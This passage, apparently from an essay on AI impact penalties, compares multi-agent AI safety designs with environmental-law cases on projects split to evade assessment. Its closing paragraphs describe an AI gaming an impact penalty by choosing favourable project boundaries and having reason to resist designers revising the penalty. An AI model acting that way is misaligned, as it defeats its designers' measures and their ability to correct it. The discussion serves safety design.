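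Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose to build the central body into a market. They expect that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They would have these agents trade services inside a closed environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. This would give the designers a full membership list, as long as nothing escaped from the market or acted through a device not registered as an agent.

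One of Tomašev and colleagues' tools is a tax on harm to others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay more for redundant text, and a high fee for text that is 95 per cent redundant, because repetition makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. The fee works when each addition makes the database slightly worse. But if it were based on the difference each addition makes, it would miss additions that do damage only in large numbers, as a leave-one-out test does. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so setting the fee would also require estimating how valuable the information is for a particular problem.

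They also propose circuit breakers, which slow down or stop the agents when some measure of the whole market passes a limit. The trigger might be a sudden rise in transactions or one group controlling too many resources. A circuit breaker responds to the total, so nobody has to decide how much each agent is to blame before acting. It could stop robots from entering a corridor once two were inside, without penalizing any of them for using an empty one. But as with RECON's monitor, someone has to decide in advance what to measure and where to set the limit.

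## Environmental law and projects divided to stay below a limit

Many governments require a study of the environmental effects of any project above a certain size. The study takes time and money, which a developer can save by dividing a large project into parts that each stay below the limit. Lawmakers and judges have therefore had to decide when several small projects count as one, and anyone designing a group test for AIs has to answer the same question.

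The European rule comes from a 1985 directive, a law that each member state carries out through its own legislation. Before a state permits a project likely to have significant effects on the environment, it must have those effects assessed. Some kinds of project always need an assessment. For others, including peat extraction and the planting of new forests, states may set limits below which a project needs none.

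### The Irish bogs

Ireland set its limits by area alone. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) examined three of them (a hectare is a square with sides of 100 metres):

| Kind of project | Assessment needed from about |
|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares |
| New forest | 70 hectares (200 before 1996) |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares |

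The forest rule partly protected against division by counting any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but it did not count land that a neighbour had planted. The European Commission, which brought the case, pointed out that different developers could together plant all of a site worth protecting. One of its examples was the Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares. Thirty developers with 69.9 hectares each could have covered it without any assessment. One developer could have done the same by leaving gaps between plots, or by waiting three years before planting the next.

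Peat extraction at Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary was divided over time. It began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares and had already spread beyond 50 by 1996, when someone asked whether it needed an assessment. That same year, the Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve the bog and its neighbour.

Many small projects cleared parts of the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare. A 1996 survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares in total, or about 4.3 hectares each. Bulldozers had levelled the limestone, and holy wells and ancient field systems had disappeared. Ireland argued that some 250 hectares were not significant in an area of about 30,000. That is less than 1 per cent, but the figure depends on where one draws the boundary. Anyone applying a group test must therefore decide what to compare the total with, as well as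 add up the parts.

### Why the Court rejected the limits

Ireland also argued that the Commission hadn't shown that anyone had abused the limits. The Court held that the Commission didn't need to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules, and a law meant to prevent damage would fail if the Commission had to wait for damage before acting.

The Court found two faults in Ireland's limits. They were based only on size, so they ignored the nature and location of a project, although a small project can destroy a sensitive site. They also ignored the combined effects of projects. Limits are supposed to help authorities pick out the projects that need examining, and they may exempt a whole class in advance only if all the exempted projects, viewed together, are unlikely to have significant effects. Peat extraction clearly failed this condition. Ireland didn't deny that no peat project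 had ever had an assessment, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry and the bogs were steadily disappearing.

The Court tested the limit itself by considering all the projects it would allow together, so it didn't have to decide which peat cutters were acting together. The equivalent test for an impact penalty is to ask what would happen if every AI under it used its full allowance.

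Adding up the effects of projects still requires a definition of what counts as a project. According to the Commission, intensive sheep farming was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, far more than the other examples put together. The Court agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had failed to show that it was a "project". Ireland had called it absurd to make farmers seek consent whenever they wanted more sheep, especially as many of them shared the same grazing. The Commission had suggested looking at the number of animals per hectare, which would measure the condition of the land, whoever owned the sheep.

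Adding up everyone's land also raises the question of who should do the assessment. If the 100-hectare limit had applied to the Burren as a whole and all 59 sites had been of average size, the first 23 would have needed no assessment, and the 24th would have needed one only because the others came first.

Ireland took years to comply. In July 2003 the Commission asked the Court to impose a daily fine of €21,600, a minister told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2005). The minister had just signed regulations that generally exempted only peat extraction below 10 hectares. Lowering the limit makes it harder to divide a project but does not by itself prevent it. Four operators could have stayed below the old limit by sharing Clonfinane's 187 hectares, and nineteen could stay below the new one.

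In June 2026 the Commission decided to take Ireland back to court. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the Commission accepts Ireland has changed its law. The Commission now complains that significant peat-cutting continues without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and that local authorities do nothing to stop it.

### A road and its timber

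Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, a US federal agency that wants to build or permit something can first write a short assessment. If the assessment finds significant effects, the agency has to prepare a full environmental impact statement. An agency that divides a project, which American lawyers call segmentation, may never have to prepare the full statement, because each part may have no significant effects on its own.

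The leading case is *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a road into the Jersey Jack area of a national forest in Idaho. The Forest Service wanted the road so that loggers could reach timber it planned to sell. It assessed the road and the timber sales separately, and according to *Case Law Details*, a collection of case summaries, the assessments for the sales did not analyse the cumulative effects of the sales or the road. The court required one impact statement for both. The rule is meant to stop agencies from dividing a project into actions that are each insignificant but have a substantial impact together, as a federal district court later explained in *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc. v. US Forest Serv* (1993).

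The rule is harder to apply when the road already exists. In Montana, the Forest Service rebuilt the Yaak River Road and sold timber nearby. A district court held that the road and the sales were not connected, noting that people had been logging in the area since 1968 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). Two years later, the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had violated NEPA in its handling of the road and related sales, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*.

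### Would one part be worth building alone?

Courts often ask whether part of a project has independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building even without the other parts. The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) applied this test to a gas pipeline. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded almost 200 miles of pipeline through four separate projects. The first added about 130 miles of larger pipe alongside the old line but left seven gaps, which the other three filled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviewed each project separately and found that the third would have no significant impact. The challengers calculated that the third project had cleared 265 acres of forest, and that all four together had permanently cleared 628.

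The court rejected the energy commission's argument that each project stood alone because each added capacity that the company sold to different customers under separate contracts. Gas entered at one end and passed through every new section on its way to New Jersey, and no section had a logical end point of its own. All four projects were also under construction or awaiting approval during the review of the third one.

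The figures show how much the projects depended on one another. The first added 350,000 units of daily capacity, about 2,700 per mile of new pipe. The third added 636,000 with only 40 miles of pipe, or 15,900 per mile. The court attributes such differences to increasing returns, since each new length of pipe or compressor adds more capacity when the rest of the system is larger. The two coordinates in the asteroid case reinforce each other in the same way.

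Independent utility concerns the benefit of a part, whereas the stand-alone test concerns its impact. Using both together detects more than either does alone. Designers would treat parts as one project if each is useless without the others, and otherwise measure each part separately:

| Case | Is one part useful alone? | Treated as | Is the joint impact detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe that needs both keys | No | One project | Yes |
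| Safe that opens with either key | Yes | Separate projects | Yes, because each has an impact of 1 alone |
| Ten tugs and an asteroid | No | One project | Yes |
| Fields in the Burren | Yes | Separate projects | No |

The last row is the weak point because each farmer gains a usable field whatever the neighbours do, just as each warehouse robot delivers its shelf whether or not others block the corridor. The American regulations in force in 2014 covered some of these cases by also requiring agencies to consider "cumulative" and "similar" actions together, such as those that share a time or place.

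The result of the test also depends on whose goal is used to judge usefulness. The x-coordinate is useful for Alice's own goal even without Bob's half of the answer, which is close to the energy commission's argument about separate customers. Designers would instead have to judge usefulness by what people want from the laser. The test would then treat Alice and Bob as one project, and the penalty would stop them from saving the Earth.

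### The railway and the oil

In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the duty to look at other projects in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted that the line might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse either. The D.C. Circuit found these effects reasonably foreseeable and cancelled the approval.

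The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five of the eight justices (reproduced by FindLaw) relies on the phrase "proposed action" in the statute. The proposed action was a railway, and the board had no authority over wells or refineries. An agency must still consider a project's own effects, even if they occur later or elsewhere, and these may include pollution carried downstream. But it need not assess a separate project, even one that the first would foreseeably cause. Courts must also defer to an agency's reasonable decision about how far its review should extend. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the ruling as excusing agencies from assessing projects that are separate in time or place or outside their control.

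Kavanaugh's main practical argument is that opponents had come to use broad reviews to obstruct projects, delaying even wind farms and solar plants, and that agencies wrote ever longer statements for fear of being sued. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute named after the case, welcomes the ruling for this reason, arguing that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a barrier that was often fatal to projects. There is also a case for leaving the review of oil wells to whoever approves them. The board pointed out that future drilling would need permission from other authorities, so the damage from a large oilfield could still be examined.

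That defence is weaker if the later projects are small. A hundred wells could each pass a separate review, like the fields in the Burren, without anyone examining the railway that made them all worthwhile. *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025), published on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticises the Court's reasoning. It calls the opinion "remarkably atextual" and driven by policy, although the Court usually claims to follow the wording of statutes. The result is also unbalanced, because the board approved the railway for its economic benefits, which come largely from carrying oil, but didn't have to weigh the full damage from producing and refining that oil.

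Under the ruling, projects that are interrelated and close in time and place may still form a single project under one agency's authority. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) suggests that leasing federal land for oil and then drilling on it could qualify, since one or two agencies control every stage and the drilling can happen only on the leased land. By the same reasoning, the forest road and its timber in *Thomas v. Peterson* should still count as one project, because the Forest Service controlled both. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* stresses that the Court still allows agencies to analyze separate projects but does not require it.

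Under the independent utility test, the railway might have counted as separate from new drilling anyway. Trucks already carry oil out of the basin over mountain roads, so a railway would be useful even if nobody drilled another well. But the test provides no exact way to decide whether it would be useful enough to justify 88 miles of track.

### One project or three?

A rule for what counts as one project can be too narrow or too wide, and a calculation shows the effect of each error. Suppose three AIs run a railway, an oilfield and a refinery. Each task is worth 1 point. None has any impact without the other two, but all three together have an impact of 0.2. With μ = 10, the penalty for their joint impact should be 10 × 0.2 = 2 points.

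| Rule | Penalty for each AI | Score for each AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answers only for its own part | 0 | 1 | All act, and nobody counts the impact |
| Each answers for the whole chain | 2 | −1 | None acts |
| All three share one penalty | 0.67 | 0.33 | All act, and the impact counts once |

The first rule encourages dividing projects into smaller parts. The second counts the same impact three times, so it prevents work whose total reward of 3 points exceeds its proper penalty of 2. The chain could also extend to the drivers who burn the fuel and the factories that make their cars, until every AI was held responsible for most of the economy. The third rule works here because someone has already decided that the chain has exactly three members.

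The Supreme Court limits the effects an agency must consider to those within its authority. A similar rule for AIs would make each one responsible only for what it controls. This rule is easy to apply, but it would allow most of the harmful combinations that a group test is meant to find, because Alice doesn't control Bob and no tug controls another.

### Courts and penalties

An overly broad rule also does less harm in law than in an AI's goal. NEPA requires only a report, and an agency that finds serious damage may still approve the project if it thinks the benefits are greater. An impact penalty has no such approval stage, so an AI that overestimates its impact doesn't do the work.

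Judges can look past how a developer has divided a project. In the pipeline case, they used maps, dates and contracts to conclude that four applications amounted to one overhaul, and evidence that a developer had planned the division would have strengthened that conclusion. The developer doesn't make that judgment, but an AI under an impact penalty estimates its own impact, using a definition its designers wrote before it started. If the definition leaves room for judgment about what belongs to the project, the AI will choose the boundary that gives it the highest score. The AI would then receive the deference that Kavanaugh wants courts to show agencies, even though it is the party the rule is supposed to restrain.

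Courts can also correct a bad rule after seeing how people exploit it, though this may be too late for the case at hand. The company had finished its pipeline by 2013, but the D.C. Circuit didn't rule until June 2014. Irish bogs kept shrinking for years after the 1999 judgment. Designers can revise a penalty only if the AI lets them, and an AI that scores well by dividing its work has a reason to keep the penalty as it is.
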